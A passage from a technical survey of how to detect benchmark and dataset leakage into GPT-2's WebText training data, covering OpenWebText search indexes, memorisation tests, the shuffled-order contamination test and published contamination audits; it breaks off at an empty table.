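The removal of near-duplicates is harder to put in a table because the description of OpenWebText is ambiguous. The builders probably kept one copy from each group of similar documents, as is usual. If they followed their rule literally and removed every copy, OpenWebText would be missing the most widely reprinted texts, which a model is most likely to memorise.

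OpenWebText also gives only the text of each document, without its web address or download date, so a match can be hard to trace. EleutherAI's *OpenWebText2* covers Reddit posts from 2005 to April 2020 with a combined score of at least 3. According to OpenWebText2's *Dataset Replication*, the makers stored each page's address with the identifiers of the Reddit posts that linked to it. A researcher who finds a test passage in OpenWebText can look for the same page in OpenWebText2, open the original posts and check their dates and karma.

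OpenWebText2 is a poor substitute for OpenWebText as the first place to search. It includes more than two years of links posted too late to be in WebText, and it contains pages in all languages. A match there is evidence of leakage only if someone posted the link before 2018, and even then the page's text may have changed before it was downloaded for OpenWebText2.

### Searching billions of tokens

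Reading 40 GB of text once takes minutes or hours, depending on the program. For a single test set, one pass may be enough. The researcher loads the test set's n-grams into memory, then scans the corpus and records every match. An index is better for repeated searches, or for searching for longer and shorter versions of a match.

The simplest index for exact search is a suffix array. It lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Suppose the whole corpus is "the pipe burst and the pipe flooded the cellar", which has nine words. Sorting the nine positions gives this list:

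| Place in the list | Starts at word | Text from there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | and the pipe flooded the cellar |
| 2 | 3 | burst and the pipe flooded the cellar |
| 3 | 9 | cellar |
| 4 | 7 | flooded the cellar |
| 5 | 2 | pipe burst and the pipe flooded the cellar |
| 6 | 6 | pipe flooded the cellar |
| 7 | 8 | the cellar |
| 8 | 1 | the pipe burst and the pipe flooded the cellar |
| 9 | 5 | the pipe flooded the cellar |

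To find "the pipe", the program first looks at the middle entry, place 5. "Pipe burst" comes before "the pipe" in the alphabet, so the program can ignore places 1 to 5. The middle of the remaining list is place 7, "the cellar", which also comes too early. That leaves places 8 and 9, and both begin with "the pipe". The phrase therefore occurs twice, starting at words 1 and 5. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so counting them takes no extra reading.

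Each step halves the list, so a search of OpenWebText, which has about 8.7 billion tokens by Oh and colleagues' count, reaches the first match in only 33 or 34 steps. The list takes about five bytes per position and the text takes two bytes per token, for a total of roughly 61 GB. Infini-gram, a search engine for training corpora, keeps its suffix array of tokens on disk and reads only the few entries each search needs. *Infini-gram mini* instead uses an FM-index, which compresses the text and its sorted order together, so the index can be smaller than the text.

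A suffix array is good at finding a given phrase, but a researcher often needs to find matches for any part of a test passage. Oh and colleagues did this with a compacted directed acyclic word graph, which has a path for every run of tokens in the corpus and merges the parts that paths share. A program follows the test passage through the graph one token at a time. When no path continues with the next token, the program drops tokens from the front of the current run until one does.

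Take the nine-word corpus again and the test passage "a burst pipe flooded the bakery". For each word, the program records the length of the longest run that ends there and also occurs in the corpus:

| Test word | a | burst | pipe | flooded | the | bakery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest matching run | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

When the program reaches "pipe", it drops "burst" because "burst pipe" does not appear in the corpus. The run then grows to "pipe flooded the", the longest match, which the program finds in a single pass through the passage.

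An inverted index lists the documents that contain each word, much as a book's index lists pages. Elazar and colleagues built theirs with the search engine Elasticsearch. This kind of index is the most convenient for finding reworded test items, because a researcher can search for documents that contain both "Quay" and "Falk", in any order and at any distance.

*Infini-gram mini* also classifies each test item by how much of its text appears in the corpus. It takes a 50-character piece starting at each word and calculates the share of pieces with an exact match anywhere in the corpus. It labels an item clean if the share is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80%, and suspicious in between. A grammar sentence shorter than 50 characters produces no pieces, so it still needs a whole-sentence search.

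Exact search can also miss matches because of leftover web formatting. One of the most common ten-token sequences in OpenWebText is "amp;" repeated five times, which Elazar and colleagues counted about 278,000 times. It is left over from the HTML code for "&". Deleting punctuation leaves "amp" as an extra word, which is enough to break a match on a name like "Marks & Spencer", so it's worth deleting "amp" as well.

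### What a hit and a miss prove

A hit in OpenWebText means that a Reddit post linked to a page with the test text and that the text was there when the Brown students downloaded it, so WebText probably had the page too. The exceptions are pages whose links had too little karma, Wikipedia articles, and text added after OpenAI's download. A researcher can check most of these by tracing the page. Hits on several unrelated sites are much stronger evidence than one hit, because WebText would lack the text only if every one of those pages were an exception.

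Finding no match in OpenWebText proves less than finding one. WebText could still contain the text on a page that disappeared before the students' download, on a page too short for OpenWebText to keep (100 tokens, for example), or on a page linked only in a comment. The page may also word the text differently from the test. But these are mostly reasons for missing a single page. If the text was on dozens of pages in WebText, some of them would almost certainly be in OpenWebText, so finding no match is good evidence that the text was not common in GPT-2's training data.

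How much a hit or a miss is worth depends on how many pages the two corpora share, and researchers can measure that.

### Calibrating the search with real WebText pages

The 250,000 held-out WebText documents that OpenAI released went through the same filters as the training pages, so they are a good sample for estimating how much of WebText is also in OpenWebText. A researcher could take 1,000 of them at random, pick a run of 50 tokens from the middle of each, and search OpenWebText for those runs. The share of documents found, r, is the estimate, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. There doesn't seem to be a published figure for r, although the calculation would take less than a day.

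Suppose, only to show the arithmetic, that r turned out to be 0.7. If a test item was on one page in WebText, searching OpenWebText would miss it 30% of the time. If it was on three unrelated pages, the search would miss all three only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. Now suppose that the researcher initially thought there was a 10% chance that the item had leaked through a single page. After a miss, the chance falls to

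(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3.2%

WebText and OpenWebText each have about 8 million documents, so if 70% of WebText's documents are in OpenWebText, about 70% of OpenWebText's documents are also in WebText. Before the researcher traces a hit, it would then have about a 70% chance of coming from a page that OpenAI also collected.

An average over all pages may not suit a particular test. News articles from large sites probably survive better than personal homepages, and released documents with fewer than 128 tokens will almost never have a match, except where a longer page quotes them. It makes sense to calculate r separately for the kinds of page likely to contain the test items. Checking news agency stories on their own would also show whether the Brown students kept one copy of a reprinted text or deleted every copy.

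### IMDB film reviews

The IMDB dataset has 50,000 film reviews, half for training and half for testing, which a model must classify as positive or negative. In *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text*, Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues (2023) asked whether WebText contained any of them. They asked because several research groups had treated the reviews as private data, fine-tuned GPT-2 on them under differential privacy, and used it to write artificial reviews. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one training example barely changes the result. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning, so it doesn't hold for any review that GPT-2 had already seen in WebText.

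Kurakin and colleagues went too far in concluding from OpenAI's list of domains that parts of the IMDB and Yelp datasets must be in GPT-2's training data. They took the list's figures, 183,080 for IMDB and 36,188 for the review site Yelp, as numbers of pages in the training data, but those numbers are not counts of final documents. IMDB also has far more than reviews, and people presumably link to a film's main page more often than to its review page.

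Their second piece of evidence is better. They used suffix arrays to look for runs of at least 50 tokens that the dataset shared with a corpus called c4/webtextlike, and found them in 136 different reviews. They call this corpus a subset of OpenWebText, but it consists of Common Crawl's copies of pages whose addresses are on OpenWebText's list, so its text comes from a different download than OpenWebText's.

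They then traced the 52nd review in the test portion to IMDB's review page for a film. A Reddit user had linked to that page in 2017, before WebText's cutoff date, but the link was in a comment, and OpenWebText takes its addresses only from posts. The review must have reached c4/webtextlike some other way, perhaps through a second link or a page that quoted it. If WebText also left out comment links, this link is not evidence that GPT-2 was trained on the review.

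The 136 matches still make it very likely that WebText contained some of the reviews, since OpenAI would otherwise have had to miss or filter out every one of those pages. Some of the pages may also reveal the labels, because IMDB shows the reviewer's star rating beside the text and the labels come from those ratings.

The matches are only 0.27% of the dataset. Even if WebText contained four times as many, about 99% of the reviews would be clean, and the leak could hardly change GPT-2's accuracy on the test. But even a single leaked review is a problem for the privacy guarantee, so Kurakin and colleagues cut every shared run of 50 or more tokens from the corpus they used to train their own model.

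### Enron emails

In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the same worry about a dataset of 33,508 emails from the energy company Enron. They fine-tuned two GPT-2 models on the emails and measured how well the models memorised 13 "secrets", such as an employee's phone and fax numbers. If WebText had included the emails, the models could have memorised the secrets before fine-tuning.

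They ran three checks on OpenWebText. No whole email appeared verbatim in the corpus. They searched for "Enron", read the few dozen matching documents, and found none from the email dataset. A search for the secrets themselves also found nothing. They took these results together as confirmation that GPT-2 had not trained on the emails.

Searching for the secrets is the most useful of the three checks. A phone number next to an employee's name is very unlikely to occur by chance, and reformatting the email doesn't change it. The first check is weaker because a web page that prints an email usually has other text around it. If Hu and colleagues compared whole documents, they would have missed such a page.

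The keyword search found only a few dozen documents that mention Enron. OpenWebText has 8 million documents, many of them news articles, and Enron was one of the most famous corporate scandals of its time, so thousands of them probably mention the company. This suggests that the search covered only part of the corpus or matched only some forms of the word.

Hu and colleagues' conclusion is probably still right for the secrets, because they also tested GPT-2 large before fine-tuning and kept only secrets that it could not reproduce. But their evidence doesn't rule out that a journalist quoted a few of the emails in an article that reached WebText. It also doesn't apply to other models. Many open models have trained on the Pile, a public corpus that deliberately includes the Enron emails.

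### Passages from reading-time studies

Some researchers had suggested that larger models' surprisal predicts reading times less well because of leakage, since a large model may memorize the passages better than a small one. Oh and colleagues tested the idea in two studies.

In the first, they compared five sets of passages with OpenWebText and with the 300 billion tokens from the Pile used to train the Pythia models. For each passage, they found the longest run of tokens that also occurs in each corpus and counted how often that run occurs.

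| Reading-time corpus | Texts |
|---|---|
| Dundee | 67 newspaper editorials |
| Brown | 13 passages from a 1960s collection of American English |
| GECO | 13 chapters of an Agatha Christie novel |
| Provo | 55 short passages from news, science magazines and fiction |
| Natural Stories | 10 passages, edited to include difficult sentence structures |

Some matches are just common phrases. To identify these, Oh and colleagues estimated the probability p of each matching run with a simple model that predicts each word from the four before it. In a corpus of n words, the chance that the run occurs at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For OpenWebText, this chance falls below 5% when p is less than about 1 in 100 billion, so they treated runs with a lower probability as more than coincidence.

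Of the five reading-time corpora, only Provo had passages that occurred in full in the training data, and most of its heavily overlapping passages occurred fewer than ten times in each training corpus. In the other four, the longest match was short compared with the passage, and runs of more than 100 tokens occurred at most twice. Oh and colleagues concluded that the reading-time corpora are little affected by leakage.

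That summary is fair for four of the five. For Provo, "fewer than ten times" is not very reassuring, since a handful of copies may be enough for the largest GPT-2 model to memorize some of the text. But few passages are affected, and Oh and colleagues published the longest match for every passage, so a researcher who uses Provo with GPT-2 can remove the affected ones and see whether the result changes. Their method finds only exact matches, so an edited text like Natural Stories could overlap with its sources more than they measured.

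The second study tested the effect of leakage directly. Oh and colleagues divided the Pile's training data into 143 chunks and found 18 that shared no run of more than 11 tokens with any of the passages. They trained three models, with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, from scratch on ten of these chunks, about 21 billion tokens in total.

They then predicted reading times from each model's surprisal, along with factors such as word length and frequency. They fitted the regression on half of the reading times and measured on another quarter how much surprisal improved the prediction. On all five sets, the larger models' surprisal helped less. The models could not have remembered the passages, so the pattern doesn't depend on leakage.

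They then leaked the passages on purpose by fine-tuning the three models on all five sets, for five steps and then for ten, with the full text in each step. The larger models' perplexity fell more, and their surprisal became an even worse predictor of reading times. Severe leakage would therefore exaggerate the difference between small and large models. The models saw the passages several times in quick succession, right before the test, and Oh and colleagues regard each step as an upper bound on the effect of one exposure during pretraining.

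These results remove one explanation for the trend in GPT-2, but they don't show that every GPT-2 surprisal value is unaffected. The largest of the three models is only slightly bigger than GPT-2 small. GPT-2 XL is almost ten times as big as that model, so it could memorize passages that the three would not.

### Twelve benchmarks in four corpora

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) report the broadest recent check that includes OpenWebText in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*. They searched for 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks in samples of up to a million documents each from OpenWebText, C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. The last three are filtered versions of Common Crawl, and FineWeb-Edu favours educational pages. An item counted as a match if it shared a run of 13 words with the sample. Each item included its passage, question and answer options, but didn't show which option was correct.

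| Benchmark | Contents | OpenWebText | C4 | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions on Wikipedia passages | 5.35% | 3.14% | 3.07% | 11.25% |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 0.58% | 0.37% | 0.64% | 1.39% |
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.15% | 0.25% | 0.64% | 4.91% |
| LAMBADA | Last words of passages from novels | 0.06% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.11% | 0.29% |
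| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 0.02% | 0.07% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| ARC-Easy | School science questions | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science questions | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.00% | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| SocialIQA | Social situations | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
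| SWAG | Choosing what happens next | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

A million documents is about one eighth of OpenWebText, so the percentages for the whole corpus are higher. If each leaked item appears on only one page, the sample would contain about one in eight of them, and the true share would be about eight times the figure in the table. If leaked items appear on many pages, the sample would already contain most of them. LAMBADA's true share should therefore be between 0.06% and about 0.5%, and MMLU's between 0.6% and about 4.6%.

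A sample can also miss a large leak completely. If one page in OpenWebText contained an entire benchmark, the sample would have a seven in eight chance of missing it, and the table would then show 0.00%. For GPT-2 this matters mainly for LAMBADA and SciQ, because the other ten benchmarks came out after 2017, though MMLU includes exam questions taken from older pages.

The 5.35% for BoolQ probably isn't a problem, because Kim and colleagues found that the matches were in the passages, as OpenAI had found with reading tests for GPT-3. The figure for WebText may also be lower, if OpenWebText includes Wikipedia pages that OpenAI removed.

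The zeros also need some caution, even for items of 13 words or more. In a short question with answer options, many of the 13-word runs cross from the question into the options. Those runs would not match a page that lists the options in a different order.

Kim and colleagues ran the audit because they wanted to rule out leakage as the explanation for another result. They had trained models from scratch on each corpus and found that a model scores higher on a benchmark when the words in its training corpus have frequencies similar to those in the benchmark. They measured the similarity with the cross-entropy

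−Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, P(w) is the same share in the corpus, and the sum runs over all words in the benchmark. Lower values mean that the two are more alike. The pattern also held on SWAG, SocialIQA and LAMBADA, where almost no items matched in the three larger corpora. A model can therefore do unusually well on a benchmark because its training text resembles it, without having seen any of the items, and a high score for GPT-2 is not in itself a sign of leakage.

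They also removed every document in DCLM that shared a 13-word run with any of the benchmarks, about 0.13% of the corpus, and trained new models on the rest. Averaged over seven benchmarks, a model trained on randomly selected documents scored 58.3% before the removal and 58.8% after. The difference is within the normal variation between training runs, so at this level of overlap, the leaked text had no measurable effect on the average score.

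## Testing GPT-2 itself for memorised items

If a page disappeared from the web in 2018, a search of OpenWebText won't find it, but GPT-2 may still be able to reproduce its text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, got GPT-2 to output passages that were no longer on the pages they came from. Anyone can run similar tests, because OpenAI released the weights of all four GPT-2 models. A clear sign that GPT-2 memorised a text is good evidence that the text was in WebText, but a text without such a sign may still have been there, because GPT-2 memorised only a small part of its training data.

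### How much GPT-2 memorised

Carlini and colleagues report that GPT-2's loss, the average surprisal that training is meant to reduce, is only about 10% lower on its training pages than on the WebText pages that OpenAI held out. The gap is similar at all four model sizes. OpenAI told them that training had gone through WebText about 12 times. Despite the small average gap, the model may still be able to recite individual texts.

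In the appendix to their paper, Radford and colleagues test GPT-2 on the Gettysburg Address, which appears about 40 times in WebText. When they prompted the model with the first sentence and a half and took the most probable token at each step, it produced the rest of the speech. When they instead sampled each token according to its probability, the text usually drifted away from the speech within 100 to 200 tokens.

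"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-2, measures how many of the 8-grams in GPT-2's continuations of held-out WebText articles also appear in the training pages. Most continuations had less than 1% overlap. The articles' real continuations had a median overlap of 2.6%, so the human-written text repeated more of the training pages than GPT-2's text did.

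To look for memorised text, Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens with GPT-2 XL. One third started from an empty prompt. Another third did too, but with extra randomness in the first 20 tokens to make the samples more varied. The rest continued snippets of 5 to 10 tokens from Common Crawl.

They then ranked the samples by how likely they were to be memorised. Low perplexity alone didn't identify memorised text well, because GPT-2 also gives high probability to repetitive text, such as "I love you. I love you." Most of their six rankings therefore compared GPT-2 XL's perplexity with another measure of the text's predictability, such as a smaller GPT-2 model's perplexity or the text's size after zlib compression. Text that GPT-2 XL predicts easily but zlib can't compress well is probably memorised.

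They took 100 of the top 1,000 samples from each of the 18 combinations, searched for them on Google, and sent all 1,800 to OpenAI, which checked them against WebText. The table shows how many of each 100 were memorised.

| Ranking | Empty prompt | Empty prompt, extra randomness | Web snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of GPT-2 XL | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Lowest perplexity in any 50-token window | 33 | 28 | 58 |
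| Compared with GPT-2 small | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with GPT-2 medium | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Compared with zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Compared with the same text in lower case | 53 | 22 | 60 |

Carlini and colleagues checked 1,800 of the 600,000 samples and found 604 different memorised passages after removing duplicates across rankings. These included 109 from news stories, 79 from log files and error reports, and 54 from licences and similar notices. None of the 18 categories covers test questions, but the researchers weren't looking for them. The 604 passages are about 0.1% of all the samples, and the true share must be higher because most samples weren't checked.

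McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*, used their access to WebText to measure copying in ordinary use. They gave GPT-2 XL the openings of 1,000 held-out pages, had it write 1,100 tokens after each, and searched the training text for what it wrote. Fewer than 5% of its 10-grams were copies, but in several cases a whole generated passage of more than 1,000 words was in WebText.

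Limiting the model to its most probable tokens increased copying, which fits the Gettysburg example. A researcher looking for memorised text should therefore take the most probable token at each step.

### Repetition, model size and the prompt

Text repeated many times in the training data is the most likely to be memorised. Across all the models that McCoy and colleagues studied, the 100-word runs that the models copied appeared in the training data more than ten times on average, while a random 100-word run typically appeared once.

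Carlini and colleagues tested how repetition and model size affect memorisation, using a page from Pastebin, a site for sharing plain text. The page listed links to Reddit threads, some of them many times. They gave each model the part that all the links share and generated 10,000 continuations. GPT-2 XL produced every link that occurred at least 33 times on the page. GPT-2 medium produced half of the links. GPT-2 small produced none, and with a hint and a more thorough search it produced only one, which occurred 359 times.

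McCoy and colleagues found no clear effect of size across all four models. GPT-2 XL copied the least, but the medium model copied less than the large one. Their result is compatible with that of the link experiment because they measured how often a model copies when it is free to write anything, while the link experiment measured what a model can reproduce when the prompt points to a particular text. A benchmark test is more like the link experiment, since the prompt contains most of the item.

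Testing GPT-2 XL therefore makes sense even if the study uses GPT-2 small. All four models trained on the same pages, so if GPT-2 XL has memorised an item, that item was in the small model's training data too, though the small model may not have memorised it.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, ran a more controlled experiment. They inserted book passages, biographies and test items into the training data up to 256 times each, choosing the number of copies at random, then trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. More copies led to more memorisation. The larger models needed fewer copies to memorise an item, and the same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus.

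GPT-2's training run was similar in size to the smaller of these corpora. It made 12 passes through 9.5 billion tokens, about 114 billion in total, so it trained 12 times on any page that occurs once in WebText. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered its loss, but the model began to reproduce passages word for word only at around 16 copies. GPT-2 XL has a fifth as many parameters, so it should memorise less. If a test item was on one page in WebText, GPT-2 XL may have a slightly lower loss on it than it would otherwise, but it probably can't reproduce the item word for word.

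A test can also miss memorised text because it uses the wrong prompt. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL continues "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of pi, but continues "pi is 3.14159" with 799. They also retested 273 memorised passages they had found by prompting with web snippets. The model did not reliably reproduce any of them from the same snippet, but it reliably reproduced nearly all of them when the prompt contained all the text before the memorised part.

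A test can miss what a model has learned if it asks a question in only one direction. Wei and colleagues inserted chat logs with random usernames into the training data. Given a username and ten personality descriptions, the 8-billion-parameter model did little better than guessing. Given a description and ten usernames, it picked the right username up to 34% of the time for logs that occurred 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing.

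### Prompting with the first half of an item

The simplest test is to give the model the first half of an item and see whether it produces the rest word for word. If it does, and the second half is long and hard to guess, the item was almost certainly in the training data.

*Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) compares two prompts. One names the dataset and asks the model to finish the item exactly as it appears there. The other asks only for a suitable ending. If the model's ending is closer to the original when the prompt names the dataset, the model has probably seen the dataset. This method doesn't suit GPT-2, because OpenAI didn't train it to follow instructions and it would continue them as text. It is better to give GPT-2 the text that came before the item on the web page or in the benchmark file.

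The test produces false alarms when the ending is easy to guess. A model would finish "After Ana and Tom left, Tom handed the keys to" with "Ana" even if it had never seen the sentence. A researcher can estimate how often this happens by writing new items in the same style and counting how many GPT-2 completes as expected.

The test also misses much of what a model was trained on. Ishihara and Takahashi's models, which were the size of GPT-2 small, could rarely continue articles that were certainly in their training data. Larger models do little better. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) gave three of them the first 50 words of passages from popular books and from books published in 2023, after the models' training data ended. When the test classed a passage as seen, it was right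 only 53% to 57% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Hiding single words worked better. They used another model to find words that are hard to guess from the context, such as the name of a minor character, and asked the model being tested to fill them in. When this method classed a passage as seen by GPT-4 in training, it was right about 82% of the time. That figure may be too high, because reviews and fan pages mention the characters of popular books, so a model could know a name without having trained on the book itself.

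GPT-2 can't fill in a blank in the middle of a text, but a researcher can end the prompt just before the surprising word. For the bakery passage, the prompt would end with "flooded its cellar. Ida", and the researcher would check whether "Falk" is among the most probable continuations. One correct word could be luck. Ravichander and colleagues counted a passage as memorised only if the model recovered at least two such words.

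### Comparing the original with reworded versions

A model can find a text more predictable than it should without being able to recite it. To detect this, a researcher rewrites an item several times with the same meaning and compares the average surprisal per token:

d = mean surprisal of the rewordings − surprisal of the original

A large positive d means that GPT-2 prefers the original wording, which it might have memorised.

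GPT-2 often gives an original passage higher probability than its rewordings because the original reads more naturally, even if GPT-2 has never seen it. Suppose the bakery passage averages 3.0 bits per token and its rewordings average 3.8, so d is 0.8. To interpret this, the researcher needs control passages that GPT-2 can't have seen, such as local news stories from 2020, reworded in the same way. If d is usually between 0.4 and 1.0 for those stories, a d of 0.8 isn't evidence that GPT-2 saw the bakery passage in training. If d never exceeds 0.3 for them, the bakery passage was probably in WebText.

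Wei and colleagues avoided the problem by starting with pairs of sentences that mean the same thing and choosing at random which one to insert into the training data. Any consistent preference for the inserted version must then come from training. GPT-2 has already been trained, so tests of it have to rely on the controls to rule out other causes of a preference.

Lower-casing the text is an easier substitute for rewording it. It works best on text with unusual capitalisation, such as headlines, and is of little use for ordinary sentences. Comparing GPT-2 XL with GPT-2 small requires no rewriting, but the larger model predicts almost everything better, so this comparison needs controls too.

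### Testing for the published order

A benchmark file lists its items in a particular order. If the order is random, a model that hasn't seen the file has no reason to prefer it to any other. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. Divide the file into groups of neighbouring items, for example 50 groups of 20.
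2. Compute the log probability of each group in the published order.
3. Shuffle the items within the group many times and average the log probabilities of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract this average from the result in step 2 to get a difference s for each group.
5. Use a one-sided t-test to check whether the mean of s is above zero.

Unlike the other tests, this one has a known false-alarm rate. If the published order is random and the researcher treats p-values below 0.05 as a detection, the test will wrongly flag about 5% of clean benchmarks.

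To measure their method's sensitivity, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model of GPT-2's design, close in size to GPT-2 XL, on data that included test sets of 500 to about 1,500 items. With ten or more copies of a test set, the p-values were tiny. With a single copy, they ranged from 0.16 to 0.48, too high to count as detection. The detection threshold was around four copies. A file that occurs once in WebText might still be detectable, since GPT-2 was trained on each page about 12 times, but the study didn't test whether repeated passes count as much as extra copies.

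Oren and colleagues also ran the test on GPT-2 XL. For comparison, they ran it on BioMedLM, a model trained only on medical papers, so its training data can't have included any of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Year | p-value, GPT-2 XL | p-value, BioMedLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 2016 | 0.084 | 0.427 |
| ARC-Easy | 2018 | 0.929 | 0.795 |
| OpenBookQA | 2018 | 0.902 | 0.236 |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 0.903 | 0.946 |
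| Natural Questions | 2019 | 0.463 | 0.595 |
| PIQA | 2019 | 0.959 | 0.619 |
| GSM8K | 2021 | 0.770 | 0.975 |

Only LAMBADA came out before WebText's cutoff date, so the other six results mainly show that the test doesn't raise false alarms on these files. LAMBADA has the lowest p-value, but it isn't below 0.05. A leak of the whole file would also contradict OpenAI's count, which found an average overlap of 1.2%. That count is stronger evidence than this test because OpenAI searched WebText directly.

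The test fails when the published order isn't random. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, which dates from 2020, because the test flagged GPT-2 or BioMedLM on them. Neither model can have been trained on those files. The questions were probably in a meaningful order, such as by topic, which makes each one easier to predict from the one before. Grammar benchmarks often have this problem because their sentences tend to be grouped by construction. The researcher can shuffle sentences only within each construction and also run the test on a model that can't have been trained on the file.

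The order test also misses any leak that didn't preserve the order of the file. It won't detect a blog post that quotes three items, or the novels that LAMBADA's passages come from.

### How reliable membership tests are

Membership tests, which include prompting and perplexity comparisons, try to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. They still work poorly on single items. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) describes their signals as weak for modern models and adds that small changes in an item's wording can change the result.

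Braun reviews the evidence and explains why published results often looked better. Many studies took the "seen" texts from before the model's cutoff date and the "unseen" texts from after it. The two groups then differ in topic and vocabulary, so a program can tell them apart without using the model. Braun trained a classifier that never queried the model under test, and it was right about 86% of the time on WikiMIA, a popular set of this kind made from Wikipedia articles. A membership test that does well on WikiMIA may therefore only be detecting which articles are newer. WikiMIA would also be useless for GPT-2 because OpenAI removed Wikipedia from WebText.

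When the two groups are truly alike, the tests do little better than guessing. Braun cites a study by Duan and colleagues, who compared training and held-out pages from the Pile on models with up to 12 billion parameters. Braun also reprints scores from models that Oren and colleagues deliberately contaminated. Six common methods had an AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) between 0.46 and 0.53 on a benchmark that occurred once in the training data, and between 0.49 and 0.50 on one that occurred twice. Results improve with more copies, as Wei and colleagues also found.

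GPT-2 may be a somewhat easier case, because it went through WebText about 12 times, while the Pile models went through their corpus about once. A researcher could measure this using documents from OpenWebText. Some of the held-out documents OpenAI released should also be in OpenWebText, and these can serve as the unseen group. Other OpenWebText documents, chosen at random, can serve as the seen group, although some of them won't have been in WebText. Both groups went through the same extraction software and cover the same years. The researcher should first check, as Braun did, that a classifier without access to GPT-2 can't tell the groups apart.

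A newer approach uses a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a network computes while processing a text. If the network processes familiar texts differently, a probe might detect this even when the output probabilities don't show it. An earlier probe by Liu and colleagues reached AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.52 on the same two contaminated benchmarks, slightly above the other methods but still close to chance.

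Braun designed a stricter version in 2026. It uses only the part of an item before the answer, because a probe given the answer may detect whether the model can solve the item rather than whether the model trained on it. Its baseline is how well a probe can separate two groups of unseen texts at each layer of the network. Braun ran it on a model that had trained on part of PIQA and compared the leaked items with items from the same file that Oren and colleagues had left out at random.

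The probe found no reliable sign of the leak with 7 copies or with 50. One of the four comparisons, at 7 copies, gave a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for uncertainty in the baseline. The model had memorised something, because the order test detected the 50 copies with a p-value so small that the computer rounded it to zero. The order test had the advantage of adding up weak evidence over the whole file and using the order of the items, which the probe ignored.

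## How much leaked text raises a score

Researchers measure how much a leak raises a score either by comparing a model's scores on test items that overlap with its training data and items that don't, or by training models with and without planted leaks. Only the first method works on a finished model such as GPT-2, but the second gives better evidence of cause and effect.

### Why overlapping items may simply be easier

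OpenAI found that GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on CoQA news documents that were already in WebText than on the others. Leaked items aren't a random sample of the test, so the gap in a comparison like this includes any difference in difficulty as well as the effect of the leak. For example, "Who wrote Hamlet?" is on far more web pages than a question about an obscure playwright, and a model would be more likely to answer it correctly even if that exact question weren't in its training data.

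Leaks that the search misses lower the estimate instead, because they raise the score of the supposedly clean items. Jiang and colleagues planted the whole SQuAD reading test in the training data of a model with GPT-2 small's design, which raised its score from 9.1 to 11.5. When they sorted the questions by overlap, the model scored 9.9 on the "clean" ones and 10.2 on the "dirty" ones, which would suggest that the leak had almost no effect. But the groups are the same size for the model without the leak, so Jiang and colleagues seem to have sorted the questions by overlap with the original corpus. Every question had leaked, including the "clean" ones, so comparing the groups could not show the leak's effect.

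The result can also depend on how long a run of text must be to count as a match. *HRM-Text* (2026), a paper on a 1-billion-parameter model, uses a test adapted from Meta's Llama reports. It sorts questions into four overlapping groups, such as those with at least 80% matching text, and treats leakage as a factor only if all four groups have unusual scores for their size. The reading test DROP met that condition when matches were runs of 13 tokens, but not when they were runs of 20.

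### Winograd problems with similar sentences in the corpus

Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, looked for similar sentences as well as copies. Take the problem "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy". They searched the training data for sentences with "couldn't lift" and "was so heavy" in that order, within ten tokens of each other. They then scored each sentence with BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank documents:

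score = Σ IDF(q) × f(q) × (k + 1) / [f(q) + k × (1 − b + b × L / M)]

The sum runs over the words q of the query. IDF(q) is higher for rarer words, f(q) is the number of times q occurs in the sentence, L is the sentence's length and M is the average length. The constants k and b control how much repetition and length matter. If a sentence has average length and contains each query word once, the fraction is 1, so the score is the sum of the IDF values.

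An exact copy of the problem scored 43.0. A sentence about a man who couldn't lift an unnamed object because it was so heavy scored 36.1, and one about a heavy box scored 26.5.

The two models tested, BERT and RoBERTa, fill in blanks in text and had further training on pronoun problems before the test. BERT had originally learned from books and Wikipedia, and RoBERTa had also learned from news, OpenWebText and a collection of web stories. The table counts a problem as overlapping if the search found any matching sentence.

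| Test set | Model | Accuracy on overlapping problems | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
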